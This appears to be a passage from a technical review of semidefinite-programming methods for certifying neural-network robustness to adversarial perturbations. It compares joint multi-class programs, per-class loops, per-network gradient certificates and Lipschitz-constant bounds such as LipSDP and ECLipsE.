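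For the 9×100 network, the last matrix grows from 201 rows to 210, and the other matrices stay the same. Each selector β_j must satisfy P[β_j²] = P[β_j], the lifted form of the condition that β_j is 0 or 1. The selectors must also add up to 1.

These conditions alone give a poor bound. For example, two wrong classes might have margins z₁ − 2.2 and z₂ − 2.2, where z₁ and z₂ are separate neurons with values between 0 and 2. Neither margin can exceed −0.2. But the relaxation allows both selectors to equal ½ and each of the products P[β₁z₁] and P[β₂z₂] to equal about 1.21. The objective is then 2.41 − 2.2 = 0.21, so the relaxation fails to certify the image.

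Boyer and colleagues prevent this with McCormick cuts, the same kind of limits that they place on products with no entry in the split matrices. For a neuron z between 0 and u, they are

max(0, P[z] − u(1 − P[β])) ≤ P[βz] ≤ min(u P[β], P[z])

In the example, each product can now be at most 2 × ½ = 1, and the bound falls to −0.2, the correct value. The program applies similar limits to the products of selectors and scores. Anyone implementing the method should rederive these formulas, because some printed versions appear to contain misprints. For instance, the printed objective adds the biases of all the wrong classes instead of only the bias of the selected class.

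Two further groups of cuts use the fact that only one class can be selected. One sets the product of any two different selectors to zero. The other makes the selected class the one with the highest score among the wrong classes. For wrong classes i and h, where u_h is the highest possible score of h, the ordering cut is

P[β_i f_i] ≥ P[f_h] − (1 − P[β_i]) u_h

If β_i is 1, this requires f_i to be at least f_h. If β_i is 0, it requires only that f_h be at most u_h.

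Before solving the program, the verifier can also drop dominated classes. If class i always scores at least 3 and class h never scores more than 2.5, h can never have the highest score, so an attacker has no reason to target it. Boyer and colleagues compare every pair of wrong classes this way, using score limits from bound propagation. The classes that remain all have overlapping score ranges.

The same test eliminates classes in the integer model of Tjeng and colleagues. On five MNIST networks at a radius of 0.1, the average number of wrong classes it eliminated, out of nine, ranged from 0 to 6.87 depending on the network. It eliminated none on the network with 298 switching neurons, probably because the score ranges were too wide to separate any classes.

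A class-by-class verifier can also skip dominated classes. If the score of class h never exceeds that of class i, neither does its margin, so a certificate for i also covers h.

### Why the joint bound cannot beat the loop

With the same constraints, the joint program cannot certify an image that the loop fails to certify. Any solution that satisfies the targeted program for class 3 also satisfies the joint program when the selectors are set to choose class 3. In the last matrix, the row for β₃ becomes a copy of the row for the constant, and the rows for the other selectors become zero, neither of which can create a negative eigenvalue. The McCormick cuts also hold, and the objective is the margin of class 3, as in the targeted program.

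The solution is therefore feasible for the joint program with the same objective value. This holds for every wrong class, so the joint bound is at least as large as the largest L_j. If the joint bound is negative, every L_j is negative and the loop certifies the image.

The argument requires only that the optimal solution for the class with the highest L_j satisfy the ordering cuts, so it doesn't matter if another class's solution gives a higher score to a class other than its target. Suppose class 3 has the highest L_j. Its optimal solution is also feasible for every other targeted program, so the margin it gives class 5 is at most L₅, which is no higher than L₃. Class 3 therefore has the highest score in this solution, and the ordering cuts hold.

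The one exception is that the joint program includes limits on the scores themselves, which a targeted solution might violate. Adding these limits to the targeted programs would remove this advantage but require two linear constraints per class.

The joint bound can also be strictly worse. We can show this by extending the earlier two-neuron example, where the true maximum is 2ε and the semidefinite bound is 2.41ε. Each of two wrong classes gets its own pair of pixels and its own copy of the two neurons, and the correct class has a fixed score of 2.7ε.

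| Method | Bound on each wrong class's score | Bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| True maximum | 2ε | −0.7ε |
| Semidefinite program for each class | 2.41ε | −0.29ε |
| Joint program | 3ε for the selected class | +0.3ε |

The loop certifies this input, but the joint program doesn't. The joint program's best solution sets both selectors to ½ and obtains 1.5ε from each class, more than half of 2.41ε. This is possible because a selector of ½ corresponds to a vector of length √½, or about 0.71, so the eigenvalue condition allows products with that selector to exceed half their full size. McCormick cuts can't restore the joint limit on the two neurons because they restrict each product separately. The result here is as loose as the linear program's. The solution also satisfies the ordering cuts if the score limits come from bound propagation, which gives 3ε for each score.

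Adding cuts can recover some of the loss. Lan and colleagues' product cuts include P[x₁z₁] ≤ ε P[z₁], which excludes this solution. A joint verifier adds such cuts to one program instead of the k−1 programs in a loop. Boyer and colleagues see this as a main advantage of their method. They use all the product cuts on two of their three networks and 60% on the third, compared with 10% in the targeted version.

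### Certified images and solve times

The tests used MOSEK on a machine with 64 cores and 264 GB of memory. The radii were 0.026 for 9×100 and 0.015 for 9×200, a version with 200 neurons in each hidden layer. The test set for both of these MNIST networks was the first ten training images of each digit. The radius was 0.001 for the third network, which classifies CIFAR-100 images.

The table shows how many of the correctly classified images were certified and the average time per image to cover all classes. Both loops split the matrix by layers.

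| Network | Joint program | Loop with 10% of the product cuts | Loop without product cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×100 | 25 of 96 in 5,896 s | 41 of 96 in 3,699 s | 41 of 96 in 559 s |
| 9×200 | 71 of 100 in 5,054 s | 56 of 100 in 12,184 s | 56 of 100 in 906 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 121 of 139 in 2,091 s | 92,776 s for one image | 72,136 s for one image |

On 9×100, the joint program did worse than both loops. It certified 16 fewer images than the plain loop, which has no product cuts, and took more than ten times as long. One joint solve took as long as about 95 solves in the plain loop. The selectors can hardly explain this, since they add only nine rows to one matrix, so most of the extra time must come from the cuts. If Boyer and colleagues count product cuts as Lan and colleagues do, using all of them means adding 30,000 for each pair of hidden layers, before any neurons are removed.

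Part of the loss in certificates comes from removing always-on neurons. The loops in the table don't do this, and it hurts the joint program most. In a separate test on ten images, the removal also cut the joint program's running time by more than 60% on images with at least 1.5 times as many always-on neurons as switching ones.

On the 9×200 network, the joint program certified 71 images, 15 more than either loop. By the argument above, combining the classes cannot explain this gain. A loop with the same 60% of the product cuts, the same score limits and an accurate solver would also have certified those 71 images, though it might have taken far longer than 12,184 seconds per image.

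It is still odd that the first 10% of the cuts gained no certificates, while 60% in a looser program gained at least 15. The score limits may have contributed, or some targeted solves may have ended without a usable bound. The comparison can't separate these explanations because the treatment of classes, the number of cuts and the removal of neurons all change together. The code is public, and running the loop with the joint program's settings on a few of the 15 images would help settle this.

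On 9×200, running the plain loop first and the joint program only on the 44 images that fail would be faster than running the joint program on every image. If those 44 images take an average amount of time, the total is 906 + 0.44 × 5,054, or about 3,130 seconds per image, instead of 5,054. This certifies at least the same 71 images. The joint program can also reuse the loop's negative bounds, so it needs selectors only for the classes that are still open. If only one class is open, the joint program has no classes to combine.

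A failed joint solve is less informative than a failed loop. Its bound holds for all the wrong classes, but a positive bound doesn't show which of them the relaxation could have ruled out. The selectors in the solution may indicate which classes are dangerous, though they can be fractional. The verifier could then split the classes into two groups and solve a joint program for each, which is a form of branching on β. Boyer and colleagues also suggest using the joint program inside branch and bound. Splitting on neurons makes more of them stable, and removing the stable ones would make each later program smaller.

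On CIFAR-100, the joint program was about 44 times as fast as the loop with cuts and 34 times as fast as the plain loop. These ratios are rough because each compares an average over many images with the time for a single image. But even if that image took three times as long as usual, the joint program would be more than ten times as fast as either loop.

The CIFAR-100 network is tiny and not very accurate. Li and colleagues, whose benchmark included the same architecture, list it as having only 50 neurons. Its verified accuracy over all 1,000 test images is 12.1%. The radius is also small, about a quarter of one brightness level on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

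These results don't show how joint certification compares with the fastest verifiers, because Boyer and colleagues compared certificates only with other semidefinite methods. Published results for networks with the same names don't provide that comparison either. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* reports that its strongest linear method certified 384 of 1,000 test images for 9×100 and 528 for 9×200 at the same radii, but those networks had ordinary training, whereas Boyer and colleagues trained theirs on adversarial examples.

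### How many classes make a joint program worthwhile

If each targeted solve takes time t and a joint solve takes time T, the joint program is faster when

k − 1 > T / t

The table applies this to the measured times, assuming that the loop solves one program for every wrong class of every image, each solve takes the same time, and T stays the same when the number of classes changes.

| Network | Classes needed to beat the loop with cuts | Classes needed to beat the plain loop |
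|---|---|---|
| 9×100 | 16 | 96 |
| 9×200 | 5 | 52 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 4 |

The plain loop is a more demanding comparison than the loop with cuts, and it certified as many images on the MNIST networks. The joint program needs somewhere between 4 and 96 classes to become faster than the plain loop. This range is too wide to give a general rule, and on 9×100 the joint program would still certify fewer images even when it was faster.

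Early stopping could change these numbers. Suppose that on 9×100 the plain loop used nine solves for each certified image and an average of three for each failed one. It would then average about 5.6 solves per image, and each solve would take 100 seconds instead of 62. On certified images, the joint program would become faster than the loop at about 60 classes instead of 96. On failed images, the loop would stay faster beyond that point.

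The CIFAR-100 figure is low because the selectors hardly enlarge the program. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the matrix that contains them has more than 3,000 rows whatever the number of classes. The 99 selectors enlarge the last matrix, which has at most about 150 rows if it doesn't contain the colour values. In a network with only one hidden layer, the last matrix does contain them, and the selectors make it about 3% larger. The joint program processes the colour values once instead of the 99 times needed when each class is targeted separately.

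In practice, k−1 should be the number of wrong classes left after faster tests. If bound propagation rules out 95 of the 99 wrong classes on a CIFAR-100 image, the loop needs four solves instead of 99. At about 729 seconds each, they would take 49 minutes, compared with 35 for the joint program, whose advantage would fall from 34-fold to about 1.4-fold.

### What happens as classes are added

Boyer and colleagues also varied the number of classes. They merged three collections of small greyscale images, EMNIST Balanced (letters and digits), KMNIST (Japanese characters) and FashionMNIST (clothing), into one dataset with 67 classes. They trained networks on 5, 20, 50 and all 67 classes, and timed both methods on one image per class at a radius of 0.01. The running time of the loop with cuts rose steeply with the number of classes, while the joint program's stayed roughly constant.

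A loop of equally long solves would produce a steep rise in time, because going from 5 classes to 67 raises the number of solves per certified image from 4 to 66, a factor of 16.5. The experiment did not include the plain loop, which is much faster on the MNIST networks. It also used a different network for each number of classes, so differences between the networks may have affected the times.

With everything else fixed, the plain loop's time grows linearly with the number of classes, not "exponentially" as Boyer and colleagues put it. Going from 100 classes to 1,000 would therefore multiply the time by ten, from 20 hours to a little over eight days per image. Exponential growth at the rate seen between 9×200 and CIFAR-100, 80-fold for 90 more classes, would multiply it by about 10¹⁹.

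They also describe the joint program's running time as "not affected by the number of classes". This fits their measurements, but it can't hold for every number of classes, because each wrong class adds a row to the last matrix and the number of cuts involving pairs of classes grows with the square of the number of classes.

| Classes | Rows in the last matrix of 9×100 | Constraints on pairs of classes |
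|---|---|---|
| 10 | 210 | about 500 |
| 100 | 300 | about 63,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | about 6.5 million |

The last column counts the limits on products of selectors and scores, the zero products and the ordering cuts, assuming no dominated classes are removed. If an interior-point solver gave each of these constraints a row in its Newton system and stored the full matrix, that matrix would take about 32 gigabytes for 100 classes and more than 300 terabytes for 1,000. At 1,000 classes, the 9×100 network's last matrix would be larger than the one that holds the pixels, which has 885 rows.

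Removing dominated classes may have kept the joint program's time stable. At a very small radius, each score can move only a little, so most of the score ranges don't overlap and few classes remain. In the extreme case, only the runner-up is left, and the joint program becomes an ordinary targeted one. That would explain why 100 classes took so little time at a radius of 0.001, but it would also mean that a loop with the same filter needed only a few solves.

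Boyer and colleagues report timings without the number of classes that remained after filtering, so it is unclear how much of the saving comes from the joint program itself. They also tested at most 100 classes, although they name ImageNet's thousands of classes as a motivation. A dataset with that many classes would test the method properly if the radius were large enough for many score ranges to overlap.

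## Solving once per network instead of once per input

All the programs so far contain the image and the radius, so the verifier has to solve them again for each new image even though the network stays the same. A program built only from the network's weights gives a bound that holds for every image, so the verifier can solve it once and reuse the bound for the whole test set. This bound is looser because it has to cover every image.

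### How fast a margin can change

In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang built a semidefinite program that is solved once per network, for networks with one hidden layer. It bounds how quickly the margin of one class over another can grow as the pixels change. They published it shortly before their per-input program.

As before, let c = w_j − w_y be the difference between the output weights of the two classes. Each ReLU has slope 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. Writing s_i for the slope of neuron i, the margin changes with pixel k at the rate Σ_i W_ik c_i s_i. If no pixel moves by more than ε, the margin can grow by at most ε times the sum of the absolute rates, taken at the steepest point along the way:

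m_j ≤ f_j(x) − f_y(x) + ε · max Σ_k | Σ_i W_ik c_i s_i |

The true slopes depend on the image x, but the method lets each slope s_i take any value between 0 and 1, so the maximum no longer involves x.

Two substitutions turn the maximum into a quadratic problem. An absolute value |a| is the largest value of t·a for t between −1 and 1, so each pixel gets its own t_k. Replacing s_i with (1 + r_i)/2 gives r_i the same range. The quantity to maximise is then

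½ Σ W_ik c_i (t_k + t_k r_i)

As in the per-input program, a lifted matrix P holds the products of all pairs from the list 1, t, r. P must have no negative eigenvalue and no diagonal entry above 1. The matrix printed in the paper attaches the single-variable term to r_i instead of t_k, so the expression above is safer to implement.

For the 784-500-10 network, P again has 1,285 rows, but each of its 1,285 linear constraints involves only one diagonal entry. MaxCut relaxations have the same form, so the new GPU solvers' short run times on MaxCut are more relevant here than for the per-input program.

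### Why ten classes need 45 programs

The weights c differ for each pair of classes, so each pair needs its own program. The order within a pair doesn't matter, because swapping the classes reverses the sign of c, and reversing the sign of every t_k restores the original value. Ten classes therefore need 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 programs, and 100 classes need 4,950.

The training objective in the paper sums over all ordered pairs, which would be 90, but the description of the implementation gives 45 matrices. The reported times are consistent with 45, since each program took roughly 10 minutes with SeDuMi, an interior-point solver, and a whole network took around 8 hours.

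Let G_jy be the optimum for classes j and y. The verifier stores these 45 numbers, and any later certificate takes one run of the network and a little arithmetic. Class j cannot win at any radius below

(f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / G_jy

and the smallest of these values over the nine wrong classes is the certified radius. One set of numbers thus serves every radius as well as every image.

The four-class example from the start shows why a constant for each pair is useful. The margins of B, C and D against A change at rates of at most 3, 30 and 15, which gives radii of 1/3, 2.5/30 and 4/15. The smallest, about 0.083, is the true safe radius. With a single constant for all the scores, the certified radius was only 0.025.

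### When the 45 programs pay for themselves

With k classes, solving once per network takes k(k−1)/2 programs, while solving once per input takes k−1 programs for each certified image. If every program takes the same compute, the two approaches use equal compute after k/2 images.

| Classes | Programs per certified image | Programs per network | Images to break even | Time per network at 10 minutes each |
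|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 45 | 5 | 7.5 hours |
| 100 | 99 | 4,950 | 50 | 34 days |
| 1,000 | 999 | 499,500 | 500 | 9.5 years |

The published times differ. At 25 minutes per class, the nine per-input programs for one image take 225 minutes, and the 45 per-network programs save time after two images. If the 25 minutes covers all nine classes, they save time after 18 images. Both numbers are far below the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set.

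A verifier can also solve each pair program only when an image needs it. The first image needs only the nine pairs that contain its correct class, and an image from a second class adds eight more. With this approach, the verifier never solves more pair programs than the number of per-input programs it would need to certify the same images.

A network trained for the certificate may need no separate solves. As in SDP-FO, any multipliers in the dual problem give a valid bound, so Raghunathan and colleagues adjusted the multipliers and the network's weights together. A full training step would need the top eigenvector of each of 45 matrices, one per pair of classes, so they picked one class at random in each step and updated only its nine pairs. The multipliers from the end of training certified nearly as many images as exact solutions did.

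### What the certificate loses

In Raghunathan and colleagues' later 2018 comparison on MNIST at ε = 0.1, this gradient certificate failed to certify 35% of the images for the network trained for it and 93% for the network trained against the linear relaxation. The per-input program failed to certify 20% for both networks.

The two-neuron example shows why solving once per network can give a looser bound. With both pixels near zero, the gradient certificate bounds the growth of z₁ + z₂ by (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε, the same as the per-input program. If the image is instead at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 0, with ε = 0.1, both neurons are off for every allowed input, so the output cannot change. A per-input verifier can show this just by bounding the neurons. The gradient certificate still allows growth of 0.241, because its program does not take into account which neurons are off.

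Most of the looseness probably comes from treating the slopes as free, because the semidefinite step adds only a bounded error. For problems of this form, the relaxed optimum is less than 1.79 times the exact one, by Grothendieck's inequality.

This also explains the 93%. Training against the linear relaxation leaves few neurons that can switch on or off near a typical image, which helps a verifier that checks one image at a time. But it does little to limit the slope in parts of the input space that contain no digits, which the gradient certificate must also cover.

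Even a weak certificate can be useful as a first test. On the network trained for the gradient certificate, PGD breaks 150 of the 1,000 test images and the certificate certifies 650, which leaves 200 undecided. If the per-input program would also have certified those 650, it now has to certify only 150 images instead of 800, which takes 1,350 programs instead of 7,200. On the network trained against the linear relaxation, the gradient certificate certifies only 70 images, but that still saves up to 630 per-input programs and requires solving 45.

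The method does not extend directly to deeper networks, because a lifted matrix holds only products of pairs of variables. With two hidden layers, each rate of change contains products of slopes from both layers, and multiplying these by t_k makes the problem cubic.

### One number for the whole network

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, which handles networks of any depth by comparing two inputs instead of following the slope. Suppose the inputs differ by Δx, neuron i's weighted sums by Δs_i and its outputs by Δz_i. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input or in the opposite direction, so Δz_i lies between 0 and Δs_i, and Δz_i(Δs_i − Δz_i) cannot be negative.

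For one hidden layer with output weights V, the program looks for the smallest ρ, together with multipliers λ_i ≥ 0, such that

‖VΔz‖² + 2 Σ λ_i Δz_i (Δs_i − Δz_i) ≤ ρ‖Δx‖²

for all vectors Δx and Δz. In a real network the sum is never negative, so the scores change by at most √ρ times the change in the input, and L = √ρ is a valid Lipschitz constant. The condition says that a matrix has no positive eigenvalue, and the matrix is linear in the unknowns. With 500 hidden neurons there are 501 unknowns, compared with 826,255 in the per-input program.

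The same L gives a certificate against every class. A margin is the difference of two scores, so it can change by at most √2 times as much as the whole vector of scores. The prediction is therefore safe within an ℓ2 radius of

(gap to the runner-up) / (√2 L)

This takes one program per network, regardless of the number of classes. A verifier could instead run LipSDP on each score difference separately. The resulting constants are never larger than √2 L, but computing them again takes 45 programs for ten classes.

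Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a tighter version with constraints on pairs of neurons, but its bound can be invalid. It assumes that the difference between two neurons' outputs changes in the same direction as the difference between their weighted sums. This fails if one neuron's sum goes from −2 to 0 and another's from 0 to 1. The first sum rises by 1 more than the second, but the first output rises by 1 less. In *ECLipsE*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) accept only the versions without these pairs, which use one multiplier per neuron or one per layer. In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) present Chordal-LipSDP, which splits the large matrix condition into smaller ones without losing accuracy. The same restriction applies to it, so its bound is valid only when the adjustable sparsity parameter is zero.

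### How the cost grows with depth and width

Using one multiplier per neuron, LipSDP took 5 seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons and 735 seconds for one with 3,000, running MOSEK on a 9-core CPU. Deep networks were harder to handle. For a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons, Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into pieces of five layers and multiplied their Lipschitz constants. This took 12 minutes, but multiplying the constants makes the bound looser.

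Each layer's multipliers interact directly only with the neighbouring layers, so the large condition splits exactly into a chain of small ones. ECLipsE solves one small semidefinite program per layer, in order. At each layer it chooses the multipliers by taking the next layer's weights into account, then keeps them fixed. These choices may not be the best for the whole network, so the final bound can be slightly looser than LipSDP's. ECLipsE-Fast uses one multiplier per layer and computes it with a formula, so it doesn't solve any semidefinite programs.

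The table follows from Xu and Sivaranjani's operation counts.

| Method | Doubling the depth multiplies the work by | Doubling the width multiplies it by |
|---|---|---|
| LipSDP | 16 | 16 |
| ECLipsE | 2 | 16 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 2 | 8 |

On a network with 50 layers of 1,000 neurons, ECLipsE-Fast took 15.63 seconds. ECLipsE exceeded the 30-minute limit even at a width of 300.

Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, tightened the fast version by using other formulas for the multipliers. On four MNIST networks, the best of these formulas lowered the bound by 3 to 8%. No formula was best in every case, so they suggest computing several bounds and keeping the smallest, which is safe because each one is valid.

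Interior-point solvers need too much memory for very large networks. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, replaced the matrix condition with a penalty on the matrix's largest eigenvalue, chosen so that the optimum stays the same. First-order methods can then solve the problem, much as SDP-FO does for single images, and the method scaled to ImageNet networks. It is meant to start from the product of the layers' largest stretch factors and improve on it. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, however, it returned bounds 10 to 100 times that product, even on moderately sized networks. Those runs may have started from a different point or stopped too early.

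*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) reviews these methods and describes the same trade-off. ECLipsE comes close to LipSDP's bound with memory that does not grow with depth, while the formula-based versions are faster and usually looser.

### Why a global constant is loose for one image

A Lipschitz constant must be at least as large as the network's steepest slope in any direction, anywhere in the input space, so its bound is no tighter for an image in a flat region. The same was true of the image above with both neurons off.

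LipSDP measures distance in the ℓ2 norm, so its certificates are looser still for per-pixel changes. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 is an ℓ2 change of 2.8. Syed and Hu's best Lipschitz bound for their smallest MNIST network is 17.32, so certifying a change of that size requires a gap of √2 × 17.32 × 2.8, or about 69, between the top two scores. An ordinary network is unlikely to separate its classes that widely. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, avoid the conversion by using semidefinite programs designed for per-pixel changes. They found these programs more precise and more scalable than earlier tools for the ℓ∞ norm, which measures such changes.

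Training can reduce a network's Lipschitz constant. Fazlyab and colleagues found much lower bounds on the constant for networks trained to be robust, though training for more robustness lowered accuracy. The networks retrained for the *SDP-CROWN* comparison were pushed further toward a small constant, so even a simple Lipschitz bound did well on them.
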